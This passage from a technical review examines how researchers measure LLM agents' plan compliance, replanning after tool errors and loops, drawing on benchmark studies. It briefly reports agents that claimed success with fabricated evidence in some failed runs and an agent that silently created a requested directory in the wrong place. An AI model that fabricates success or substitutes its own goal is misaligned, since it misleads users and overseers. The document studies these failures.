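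However, each model also solved some issues without the plan that it had failed with it: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Much of this was chance, as the numbers fall to 4, 16, 4 and 7 among issues with stable outcomes. The researchers read these logs and found that the plan told the agent to reproduce the bug, and the agent wrote an incorrect test, then kept changing its patch but failed to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

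The researchers suspect that the models may have memorized some of these solutions during training. The models may also have been able to work out the right patch on their own, and the bad test may have misled them. In either case, following the plan made the result worse.

### Changing the plan

If an agent uses its plan, changing one phase should change what it does. With reproduction removed from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often still reproduced the issue, but less consistently than with no plan at all. Omitting the phase from an otherwise complete plan apparently made them somewhat less likely to do it. Both models solved notably fewer issues. Removing validation greatly reduced GPT-5 mini's performance, because it relies on tests to find and correct faulty patches. It made little difference to DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip validation when it has no plan.

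DeepSeek-R1 did very badly in both settings, mainly because it wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the harness could not execute them and eventually ended the run. This happened in 349 runs when the plan lacked the reproduction phase and in most runs when it lacked validation. The unsolved runs without validation had a phase compliance of only 0.20 but a fidelity of 1.00, because a run that breaks down early has little chance to add extra phases. An analyst who saw only the scores might think the model had ignored the plan.

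Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. The results for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini give this some support. DeepSeek-R1's results support it less, because the changed instructions seem to have disrupted its tool use as well as its approach to the problem.

Adding a phase for running the repository's existing tests changed the success rates of Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini very little, because they already ran those tests. DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer issues with this phase, perhaps because long test outputs early in the run led it to focus on setting up the environment. Adding a final phase for summarising the changes had almost no effect on these three models. DeepSeek-R1 again failed to make proper tool calls, this time in 413 runs.

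When the researchers put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small mostly kept to its usual order, as the first section described. Its order compliance in solved runs was 0.75, the score for one misplaced phase out of four. The new order made no real difference to DeepSeek-V3's results. It solved 196 issues instead of 191, but its success rate on the issues with stable outcomes went from 38.3 to 38 percent.

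Liu and colleagues used reminders to test whether agents lose track of a plan as the log grows. They report that repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and raised success rates. The average compliance scores changed very little, except that DeepSeek-R1's score in unsolved runs fell from 0.72 to 0.42. DeepSeek-V3's overall score rose by 0.02 in both solved and unsolved runs, Devstral-small's rose by 0.01 in unsolved runs only, and GPT-5 mini's did not change. If the reminders helped, they probably did so in ways that barely affect a count of phases, for instance by keeping the agent focused on the issue.

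On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13 percent lower on average. The agents gave up early on writing tests to reproduce the bug and used existing tests to check their patches. The DeepSeek models often alternated between navigation and patching and never reached validation. SWE-bench Pro problems are both harder and less likely to be in the training data, so it is unclear which difference caused the drop. The sample is also small and unusual because most problems were too hard for these models, and the researchers kept only the 31 that at least one model had solved with the standard plan.

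### Plans that the agent declares

To study declared plans, Oota and colleagues asked three models, all released in 2026, to choose one of four planning modes and then write a plan:

- Predefined: a fixed list of steps, which the agent does not revise.
- Sequential: one step at a time, with changes to the remaining steps if a result calls for them.
- Hierarchical: a goal divided into subgoals, and those into smaller tasks.
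- Search: several alternative plans, from which the agent chooses the best.

The model then worked with its plan as context, and a rule-based program checked the log. The program removes plan text that does not call for an action and matches each remaining step to an action, using separate rules for each benchmark. It looks for the best match that preserves the plan's order. Other actions may come between the matched ones, but every step that the program can score must have a match.

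In one ALFWorld task, for example, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent visited two countertops before it found a mug. The extra visit does not count as a departure from the plan, because every step still has a matching action in the right order.

This check is much stricter than the compliance formulas. In the illustration, the agent's changelog item has no matching action, so the entire log would fail, even though it scores 0.86 on plan compliance.

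The table shows the percentage of logs that passed, as a range across the three models. Mind2Web and WebArena are benchmarks of tasks on websites.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0–1.2 |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 |
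| WebArena | 42.2–67.9 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 |

The abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 percent for the first three benchmarks, but the paper's results go as low as 12.1 percent, for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench Verified.

Longer plans usually passed less often. Oota and colleagues take this as a sign that agents drift away from long plans, but a strict check would produce a decline even without drift. An agent with an 80 percent chance of carrying out each step would complete 41 percent of four-step plans and only 17 percent of eight-step plans. The decline for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Mind2Web is roughly what such a constant rate would produce. On ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B's pass rate falls from 49.6 percent for plans of four or five steps to 4.8 percent for six or seven, which is far too steep for a constant rate to explain. The agent may have drifted there, or the tasks with longer plans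 may have been harder.

Plan length also complicates the comparison between modes. On ALFWorld, agents kept to 0.8 to 11.4 percent of their hierarchical plans and 30.5 to 49.4 percent of their sequential ones. But the hierarchical plans averaged nine or ten steps, and the sequential ones only four or five.

All these percentages are approximate, because it is often unclear whether a log follows a plan. Two people independently judged 100 ALFWorld logs and agreed on 71. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35. The program's kappa with each person was about the same, at 0.31 and 0.34.

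### Making the agent keep to its plan

Oota and colleagues also built a separate executor for each mode, software that controls which step the agent works on next. With the predefined executor, for instance, the agent goes through its list in order and cannot change it. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark and model | No plan | Plan as context | Predefined executor | Best executor |
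|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 91.8 (search) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 79.6 (search) |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 60.0 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 33.0 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemma-4-26B | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 29.0 (hierarchical) |

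Giving the model its plan as context helped little, while the best executor helped a great deal. The largest gains came from more than just keeping to a list. The predefined executor, which tests the effect of keeping to a list most directly, made a large difference only for Gemma-4-26B and, on SWE-bench Verified, for Qwen3.6-35B.

The search executor also has the advantage of trying several plans (3.2 on average on ALFWorld) and having a language model judge pick the best result. To measure how much this matters, the researchers ran the agent three times without a plan and had the same judge choose. On ALFWorld, the agent solved 52.6 percent of tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 66.4 percent with Qwen3.6-35B, still well below the search executor. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 41.0 and 30.4 percent, close to the 44.2 and 33.0 percent solved by the best executor, which made one carefully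 controlled attempt.

Enforcing the order of steps also doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the plan. With the predefined executor on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash declared 4.8 steps per task but completed only 1.4 within its budget. It solved 37 percent of tasks but completed the whole plan in only 1 percent. Either most of the declared steps were unnecessary, or the measure missed much of the work. Either way, the number of completed steps is a poor guide to whether the agent solved the task.

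The models also seem to do little planning when they choose a mode. Oota and colleagues randomly reassigned each model's chosen modes among the tasks and estimated how many tasks it would then have solved. The original choices were not reliably better than the reassigned ones for any model on any benchmark. A model that announces a hierarchical plan may tend to do so whatever the task is.

### When a departure is justified

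The main objection to all these measures is that they count a sensible change of plan as a violation. GPT-5 mini is a good test of this objection because it adapts to the difficulty of the problem, according to Liu and colleagues. When the issue description already shows where the bug is, the model tends to skip reproducing the bug and go straight to writing the patch. On harder problems, it follows the plan more closely.

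The results for easy issues support the objection. GPT-5 mini's average compliance was 0.75 in runs that solved the issue and 0.81 in runs that did not. Skipping a phase lowered the score without visibly harming the result. Running the repository's existing tests also lowers the score, even though Liu and colleagues recommend doing so.

The results on hard issues are less clear. Compliance rose to 0.83 in solved runs, which fits the idea that the model adapts, but fell to 0.68 in unsolved runs. If the model simply followed the plan more closely on hard problems, compliance should have risen in those runs too, though many of them may have ended before validation. The hard group is also small. Oota and colleagues count only 45 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that would take a person more than an hour. Another possible explanation for the easy issues is that the model remembered some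 of the fixes and so did not need to reproduce the bug. A compliance score cannot show whether the model skipped a step through good judgement, because it remembered the fix, or because it gave up.

The objection applies even more directly to Oota and colleagues' program. The sequential mode allows the agent to revise its remaining steps, but the program still requires every step of the original plan. If permitted revisions caused many of the failures, sequential plans should fail more often than predefined ones of similar length. They did fail slightly more often on SWE-bench Verified, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to 23.0 percent of its sequential plans and 29.6 percent of its predefined ones. But on Mind2Web, the same model kept to 56.6 percent of its sequential plans and only 29.0 percent of its predefined ones. The models chose the modes themselves, so the tasks differ between modes,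 but revisions probably do not explain most of the failures.

A language model acting as judge can take revisions into account. Oota and colleagues also measured how much of a plan the agent completed, and told their judge to use the revised plan whenever the agent had explicitly changed it. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which proposes a set of such judges, assesses the original plan and any new plan separately, and considers whether the agent explained the change. However, it always penalises the agent for leaving out a tool call or subtask that the plan required, even if the final answer is just as good.

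This solves only part of the problem, because the judge needs a written revision or explanation. An agent that drops a step for a good reason but writes nothing about it looks the same as one that forgot the step. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal that something may need attention, and advise against training agents to maximise it. A low score therefore gives an analyst a reason to read the log at the point where the agent left the plan.

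## Detecting replanning after a tool error

Tool errors are useful for studying planning because they often block the agent's next intended step. To detect replanning, researchers find the error in the log, choose how many later steps to examine (the window), and classify what the agent did in those steps. A poor choice at any of these stages can make ordinary work look like replanning or hide a real change of plan.

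### Finding the error

Some errors are marked explicitly. A tool can attach an error flag to its result, and a shell command returns an exit code, which is normally zero if the command succeeded. But a non-zero code does not always mean that something went wrong. The search command `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, which may be what the agent wanted to know. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) classes non-zero exit codes as ambiguous because the right next action depends on the context.

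Where there is no flag, researchers have to search the text. Searching for words such as "error" produces false positives, since an agent may successfully open a file that contains the word. Woo and colleagues' software therefore reads the flags first, then applies rules for known agents, and finally looks for standard error prefixes.

*Unveiling Pitfalls* (Chen, Ma and Jiang, 2025), an early study of errors in agent logs, searched tool results for text patterns that indicate Python errors. It covered 3,977 logs from eight agents that ranked near the top of SWE-bench Verified in January 2025, three of them running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About half the logs contained at least one error. The agents solved 54.6 percent of tasks in these logs and 54.4 percent in the others, so a single error evidently did little harm. The success rate was 58.6 percent with one or two errors, but it fell to 37.2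 percent with 11 to 15 and to 22.6 percent with more than 20. Hard problems may produce more errors, so the decline does not show that the errors caused the failures.

The good results with one or two errors make more sense if some of the errors were intended. To reproduce a bug that raises a TypeError, an agent has to trigger that TypeError, and a text search will count it as an error.

Other errors produce no message. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's directory failed without output. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to commit the files.

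Tool failures that produce no error message are probably not rare. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected failure reports from 1,774 public projects that supply tools to agents, and used a language model to classify them. Of the failures they kept, 71.2 percent were explicit errors, 19.1 percent were wrong or malformed results with no error message, and 9.7 percent were delays or missing responses. These are shares of reported failures, so they may undercount slightly wrong results, which developers may never notice.

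Experimenters can avoid the problem by creating the faults themselves. Iannillo and colleagues place software between the agent and its tools to inject faults and record each one. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) replaces a tool that the agent needs with a corrupted one, and the agent has to notice and find another route. Logs of deployed agents have no such record of faults, so a detector run on them will mostly find errors that are explicit in the log.

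### Choosing the window

The simplest window is one step long. Woo and colleagues look only at the agent's next action after the failed result, which is enough for their question of whether it retries, corrects the call or stops. One step is usually too short to detect replanning. In the illustration, the agent repeats the same action immediately after the first package error at step 4 and installs the package only at step 10.

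Zhao and colleagues measured how long recovery took in 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, using three harnesses and seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed attempts a median of 12. A five-step window would therefore miss up to half of the successful recoveries. A much longer window would include more of them, but also more changes unrelated to the error.

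It also matters where the window starts. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, annotators marked three points:

- the decisive error, which in hindsight determined the failure;
- lock-in, after which they saw no successful correction;
- the first visible sign that something was wrong.

The medians were about step 7, step 12 and step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. In the website example, lock-in came at step 6. A window that opens with the error message at step 23 therefore starts 17 steps too late to include any useful change of plan.

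*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports similar evidence from a close reading of four runs. The decisive step was usually the one where the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis, and it often looked harmless. In one run, the decisive step was a file search that switched to the wrong class, after which the agent's estimated chance of success dropped from 9 in 32 to zero. Older LLM judges tended to mark the action that followed instead, such as the faulty fix or the failing test.

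An agent cannot respond to an error it has no sign of, and the decisive error is hard to spot without knowing how the run ended. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of each run and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. The model identified 18.2 percent of the runs that had, or 28.8 percent when it was also given the task's main requirements. For detecting replanning, it seems best to start the search window at the first visible error and analyse the origin of the failure separately.

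Repeats of the same error are easier to interpret as one episode. In the illustration, the package error occurs at steps 4, 5, 6 and 9. Treated as one episode, it starts at step 4 and ends at step 11, when the test finally runs. This avoids counting four separate errors whose windows overlap.

### Classifying the response

Six classes cover most of what an agent can do after an error:

| Class | What the agent does | Example |
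|---|---|---|
| Identical retry | Repeats the call unchanged | Steps 5 and 6 of the illustration |
| Corrected arguments | Repeats the call with other values | Supplies the text to replace after an edit fails because that field was empty |
| Other tool, same subgoal | Reaches the same intermediate goal in another way | Uses a shell command after the search tool fails |
| New subgoal or order | Adds, drops or moves part of the work | Postpones the tests and repairs the build first |
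| Question to the user | Asks for information or permission | Requests a missing access token |
| Giving up | Stops without finishing | Reports that it cannot complete the task |

*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks that agents carry out through software interfaces, uses a similar but more detailed codebook. Its 14 recovery strategies include retrying the same action, changing its parameters, switching tools, backtracking and changing strategy. Some others describe how the agent got its information, such as reading the error message or looking up the correct ID. An agent may do both and then retry with the new ID, so an analyst has to decide whether one response can have several labels.

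The class alone does not show whether the response was sensible. Woo and colleagues distinguish four kinds of error:

- A transient error, such as a dropped connection, should clear by itself, so the agent should normally repeat the call.
- A fixable error names the value that is wrong, so the agent should correct it.
- An unrecoverable error, such as a refused permission, calls for stopping and telling the user.
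- An ambiguous error, such as a missing file, has no single right response.

Repeating the identical call can be the best response to a transient error, but agents often don't do it. Woo and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on transient errors. When the error appeared only in the tool result, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases.

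Timeouts are harder, because the tool may have done its work before the connection failed. If the call was a payment, repeating it could charge the customer twice. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) accepts a retry only if there is proof that the call never ran, or if the agent reuses an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when another key in the prompt was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when that key was labelled "Candidate recovery key". To judge a retry after a timeout, an analyst needs both the log and the tool's guarantees about repeated calls, and has to check the key as well as the rest of the call.

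An agent can also repeat a command without being stuck. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) instructs its LLM judge to count a response as a substantive correction if the agent repairs the condition that caused the failure, or adopts another tool or strategy that avoids it. In the illustration, the agent meets this test by installing the package at step 10. At step 11 it runs the same command as at step 6, but calling this an identical retry would be misleading because the package is now installed.

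### Local repair or replanning

Local repair means correcting a failed step while keeping the same subgoal and later steps. Correcting the tool call's arguments is normally local repair. Replanning means changing the subgoals, their order or the method because of new information. An identical retry is neither, because it changes nothing. Using another tool for the same subgoal can be either, depending on how much of the remaining work changes.

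If an agent writes a test to reproduce a bug, the test should fail before the repair. The step has succeeded even though the exit code is non-zero and the output may contain an error, and editing the code next is already part of the plan. A detector that ignores this will wrongly report replanning in every run that follows the usual repair sequence. In the illustration, the test fails at step 4 as planned but for the wrong reason, and the analyst has to read the message to see this.

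When a test fails because a package is missing, installing the package adds a step that the plan did not contain, which could count as a new subgoal. But the plan is still to run the same test and then carry on as before, so local repair is the better label. If the installation takes twenty steps and the agent has to change the project's version of Python, the right label is less clear. The analyst then has to choose a level of detail and use it for all logs.

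**A substitute for what the user wanted.** In another run from Zhao and colleagues, the task was to create a shared directory under /srv. The agent tried to use `sudo`, a program for running commands as an administrator, and got an error because the program was missing. It wrongly concluded that it lacked permission, so it eventually created the directory somewhere else. The user had asked for a directory under /srv, so the agent had changed the goal. Someone looking only at the commands could mistake this for a corrected argument, since the agent changed a path.

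It helps to check whether the error affected other parts of the work and whether the agent dealt with them. *ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark for agents that call several tools in parallel, scores diagnosis and replanning separately. The diagnosis score includes whether the agent recognised which later steps the error affects, and the replanning score includes whether it also fixed the earlier or later work connected with the failure. An agent can pass the diagnosis item and fail the replanning item, for example if it correctly explains that a lookup returned the wrong customer but fixes only the lookup and not the email it has already drafted.

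### Three signs that can disagree

Researchers can look for three main signs of replanning: the agent edits its to-do list, writes that it is changing its approach, or moves to a different phase of work.

An edited list seems the most direct sign of replanning, although agents also edit lists because their instructions require it. One coding-agent prompt, reproduced in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), tells the agent to update its plan and explain why whenever the plan changes mid-task. If the agent obeys, the explanation is excellent evidence. But the harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* also requires the agent to mark each item as completed as soon as it is done, and to resend the complete list with every update, so most updates in such a log will probably be bookkeeping. The analyst should compare each list with the previous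 one, ignore status changes, and look for items that the agent added, deleted, reworded or moved. Even a new item may only restate an old one in more detail.

A statement in the text can give the reason for a change, which neither of the other signs does. But the agent may not do what it wrote. In the `sudo` example, the agent wrote at step 4 that it would pivot and create the users without `sudo`. The command below that statement is identical to the previous one, including `sudo`. A search for words like "pivot" would have wrongly counted this step as replanning.

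A change of phase can be detected in every log because it requires neither a list nor any text. Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, in *A Time-Based Visualization for Agent-Based Codebase Interactions*, present a tool that tags actions as discovery, reading, writing or execution and draws them on a timeline, so a developer can see whether an agent went back to exploring after a failure. When they ran one agent ten times on the same bug, one attempt repeatedly alternated between editing and testing, while another edited without running any test afterwards. The alternating run changes phase every few steps, but this is normal when repairing code and need not indicate replanning. The tagging rules can also miss a real response to an error. Installing a package with `npm` and running a test are both tagged "execution", so an agent that fixes a missing dependency by installing it with `npm` would show no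 change of phase.

The three signs give different results in the illustration. The phase changes at step 7, when the agent opens timezone.py after three package errors. The agent addresses the cause only at step 10. It never edits the declared plan, and the log contains no text explaining either step.

The change at step 7 may therefore have nothing to do with the error. The installation at step 10 is clearly a response to it, but only a local repair. The episode is probably best described as two useless retries, some work of unclear purpose, and a late repair, with no good evidence of replanning. A detector that used only the phases would have reported replanning at step 7, and one that used only the list would have reported that nothing happened.

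### Comparing errors with other steps

Agents often change phase, so some changes will follow an error by coincidence. To estimate how many, researchers need the base rate, which is how often the phase changes after steps without an error.

Suppose that the phase changes after 40 percent of errors and after 30 percent of other steps. (Both figures are invented.) The difference is

P(change | error) − P(change | no error) = 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10.

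Of every 100 errors, 40 are followed by a change of phase, but about 30 of those changes would be expected without the error. Only the remaining 10 suggest an effect of the error. Reporting that "agents replan after 40 percent of errors" would overstate the effect by a factor of four, even if every extra change were real replanning. The comparison also doesn't show which 10 of the 40 changes were the extra ones.

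The uncertainty in the difference also depends on the number of steps. If the steps are independent and there are n in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.40 × 0.60/n + 0.30 × 0.70/n). With 100 errors and 100 other steps, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 23 percentage points, so there may be no difference. With 1,000 of each, it runs from about 6 to 14 points. Steps from the same run resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

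The other steps also have to be comparable. Many errors come from running tests, and an agent often changes phase after a test whether it passes or fails. Comparing failed tests with file searches would mostly measure the difference between testing and searching. A better comparison would be between failed and passing tests at a similar point in the run.

The illustration shows that the raw count can mislead. If General counts as a phase and the final submission is left out, the phase changes after two of the four package errors and after six of the eight other steps, so this agent changed phase less often after a package error than after other steps. Four errors are too few to draw conclusions about agents in general, but the change at step 7 looks much less remarkable given these rates.

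The same comparison works for the other signs. If an agent updates its to-do list every few steps, an update soon after an error is weak evidence that the error caused it.

### What happens after the error

Chen and colleagues measured recovery by the share of errors that occurred more than once in the same task, counting each combination of agent, task and error line as one instance. The share was 71 percent for OSError, which usually concerns files or system calls, but this was only five of seven instances. It was 34 percent for syntax errors and 14 percent for missing modules, the most frequent error in the study. Agents therefore seem to have fixed most missing packages at the first attempt, unlike the agent in the illustration.

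Recurrence is only a rough measure of failed recovery. An agent that deliberately runs a failing test before and after each edit will see the same error several times. An error may also disappear because the agent stopped trying, which would look like success. These agents are nearly two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

Zhao and colleagues avoid some of these problems by having people read the runs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and human annotators checked and finalised them. They found that 71 percent of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. In the failed runs, they classified what the agent mainly did after lock-in:

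| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The agents that repaired the wrong problem are the most important case for detecting replanning. They noticed that something was wrong and tried one repair after another, so a detector would probably count this as a response to the error. Each repair often looked reasonable on its own, but the repairs were based on a wrong diagnosis. An agent can change its plan repeatedly and be no closer to recovering than one that repeats the same command. A detector should therefore record separately whether the agent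 changed course and whether its response addressed the cause of the error.

Failures also began most often with a wrong belief. In 57.9 percent of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common single cause, at 30.7 percent, was acting on an unchecked assumption, as in the `sudo` example.

Agents in failed runs responded to visible error signals less often than agents in successful runs, but part of this gap may reflect how little opportunity they had. The signals appeared in similar shares of successful and failed runs (74 and 72 percent). Agents responded to at least one signal before lock-in, the point at which recovery becomes impossible, in 92 percent of successful runs and 37 percent of failed runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends mainly on whether the agent acts on the signal. However,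 a successful run never reaches lock-in, so a response at any time counts. In a failed run, only responses before lock-in count, and the first visible signal typically came after it.

### Whether revised plans are better

In the studies so far, researchers had to infer that an agent had replanned. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) made replanning a separate stage, so the log shows exactly when it happened. They used 104 tasks on live websites from the Mind2Web-Live benchmark, mainly with the small model gpt-5-nano.

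The model writes a plan of subgoals and carries them out one at a time. After each one, an LLM judge checks whether the agent achieved it. If a subgoal still fails after several attempts, the harness prompts the model to decide whether the plan can be saved. If it can, the model plans the remaining work from the last completed subgoal, which the paper calls "local adjustment". Otherwise, the model discards the plan and writes a new one, which the paper calls "global replanning". Both involve new subgoals, so even local adjustment goes further than local repair. The harness allowed only one round of replanning.

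The researchers compared the plans with human plans, using steps that experts had marked as essential. They tested plans in ordinary language and in PDDL, a formal notation for stating what must be true before each action and what the action changes.

| Percentage | Ordinary language, before | After replanning | PDDL, before | After replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps with an exact match in the agent's plan | 60.6 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 59.0 |
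| Human steps missing from the agent's plan | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| Agent's steps that match some human step | 70.6 | 65.0 | 84.6 | 84.6 |

The revised plans were mostly less similar to the human ones, yet the agent completed more subgoals and tasks with them. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that the agent's plans became easier to carry out once it had explored the site. If so, similarity to a human plan is a poor measure of a revision's quality.

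Part of the jump from 2.2 to 14.5 percent may come from the model's instructions. When it chose to keep its plan, it was told to list only the remaining steps, so steps it had already completed could count as missing from the new plan. Replanning also gave the agent another attempt at the task, and some of the gain might have appeared if it had simply tried the old plan again. Comparing results with and without replanning cannot separate the effect of a new plan from that of another attempt.

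A subgoal can fail even when the plan is good. Even with the human plans, gpt-5-nano completed only 36.4 percent of tasks. On an amusement park website, for example, the agent correctly planned to select a particular park but failed three times to choose it from the menu. It needed a better way to operate the menu, and a new list of subgoals would have helped only if it avoided the menu.

The experiment therefore suggests that replanning can help when the harness requires it, although Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the most difficulty carrying out its subgoals, gained very little. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent would detect on its own that its plan had failed.

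### Who changed the plan

In logs of deployed agents, the user, rather than the agent, may notice the failure and change the plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives an idea of how often users make such decisions. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions concerned matters such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and about 20 percent of the execution decisions.

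If the same division held after errors, users would make most changes of approach and the agent would make most local repairs. But the averages cover whole sessions, and the first request alone may contain several planning decisions. An agent might make a larger share of the decisions midway through a long turn, when the user is not watching. Anthropic found that Claude took about 16 actions per turn in sessions where it made over 80 percent of the planning decisions, against an average of around 10. Long turns like these are the best place to look for unprompted replanning.

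Recovery also depended on the user's expertise. Anthropic looked separately at troubled sessions, which had clear evidence of failure such as an error, a failed test or a dissatisfied user. The share that ended in success, confirmed by evidence such as passing tests, rose from 4 percent for users whom the classifier rated as novices to 15 percent for experts, after adjustment for the type and value of the work. Anthropic calls a troubled session abandoned if it fails and produces no code, which happened in 19 percent of the novices' troubled sessions and 5 to 7 percent of the others. When a log stops after an error, the user may therefore have given up, so the analyst should assign it to the agent's "giving up" class only if a final message supports that.

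Users can also change a plan before the work starts. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that shows the user the agent's written plan and asks for approval. The user can reject it and say what to change. Once the user approves a plan, the harness copies its steps into the to-do list automatically, so new or reworded items in the list don't show that the agent replanned by itself.

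The harness may also intervene after an error. According to Woo and colleagues, a plugin for Google's ADK agent framework retries a failed tool up to three times with guidance on what went wrong, and Claude Code lets developers add text to the conversation after a failed call. Their own software can restate the error in a new user message and add a sentence, such as an instruction to correct the value and try again. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

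That added message appears only in the request sent to the model, not in the agent's conversation history, so a log saved from that history would show the agent correcting course for no visible reason. An analyst can rule out prompting by the user by checking every message between the error and the change, including corrections sent while the agent was working. To rule out prompting by the harness, the analyst also needs the harness's settings and, ideally, the exact requests it sent to the model.

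## Counting loops and abandoned subgoals

An agent that meets an obstacle may repeat the same actions without making progress, which researchers call a loop, or drop part of the work and carry on, instead of repairing the failed step or changing its plan. Analysts can look for both in the tool calls, even when the log contains no reasoning. But the number of loops they find depends heavily on how they define a loop, and any good plan involves some repetition.

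### Five definitions of a loop

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, require an exact match. A step is a repeat if the agent has made the same call at any earlier point in the run and received the same result. Let aₜ be the call at step t, oₜ its result, and κ a function that removes differences in spacing and in the order of the arguments. The signature of a step is xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ), and

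sₜ = 1 if xₜ = xᵢ for some i < t, and sₜ = 0 otherwise.

The results must match character for character. A run counts as looping if it contains at least one such step, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes how the coding harness OpenDev detects loops from repeated tool calls, ignoring their results. OpenDev turns each call's tool name and arguments into a fingerprint, a short code that is the same for identical calls. It keeps the fingerprints of the last 20 calls and raises an alarm when one occurs three or more times, even if not consecutively.

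*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop more broadly for the coding agent at Meta, as a cycle of repetitive actions or reasoning with little or no progress. Signs include three or more identical or similar calls in a row, repeated edits to the same file, and long reasoning without progress. A language model reads each log to detect these loops.

*The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies agents in simulated text worlds, where a typical loop is reopening the same empty drawer. Its LLM judge counts an action as repetitive only if it is identical or functionally equivalent to an earlier one, follows negative feedback, brings no new information or change, and does not advance the task. In an example from the judge's instructions, reopening a cabinet the agent knows to be empty counts as repetitive, but opening it later with a key does not.

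The graphs in the section on coding suggest a fifth definition, in which a loop is any path that returns to a node. Under this definition, an agent loops whenever it repeats a call, whatever the result and however long ago it last made that call.

These definitions can give different counts for a clear case. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that had to count clusters of servers on a grid. It ran the same search three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. Two of the three searches are repeats under the exact rule, but a judge who required negative feedback would count none, because every search succeeded.

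### The illustration under these rules

In the illustration, the agent runs the same test command at steps 4, 5, 6, 9, 11 and 13. The first four runs stop with the same package error, the test itself fails at step 11, and it passes at step 13.

| Rule | Steps that count | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Same call and same result as any earlier step | 5, 6, 9 | 3 repeats |
| Same call as any earlier step (return to a node) | 5, 6, 9, 11, 13 | 5 repeats |
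| Same call at least three times within the last 20 calls | 6, 9, 11, 13 | 4 alarms |
| Three or more of the same call in a row | 4 to 6 | 1 episode |

Matching both the call and its result is the best way to count loops in this log, because it leaves out steps 11 and 13, where the agent learned something new. OpenDev's rule can't compare results because the harness checks each call before running it. After an alarm, the harness skips the call and adds a warning to the conversation. If the agent then repeats the call, the harness asks the user whether to allow it. In this log, the agent would have received a warning at step 6. If it had carried on, the user would have had to approve the later test runs, including the useful ones.

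Xu and colleagues' conditions clearly cover steps 5 and 6. Step 9 is arguable, because the agent had edited the code since then and had some reason to rerun the test. But no edit to dates.py could have installed the missing package.

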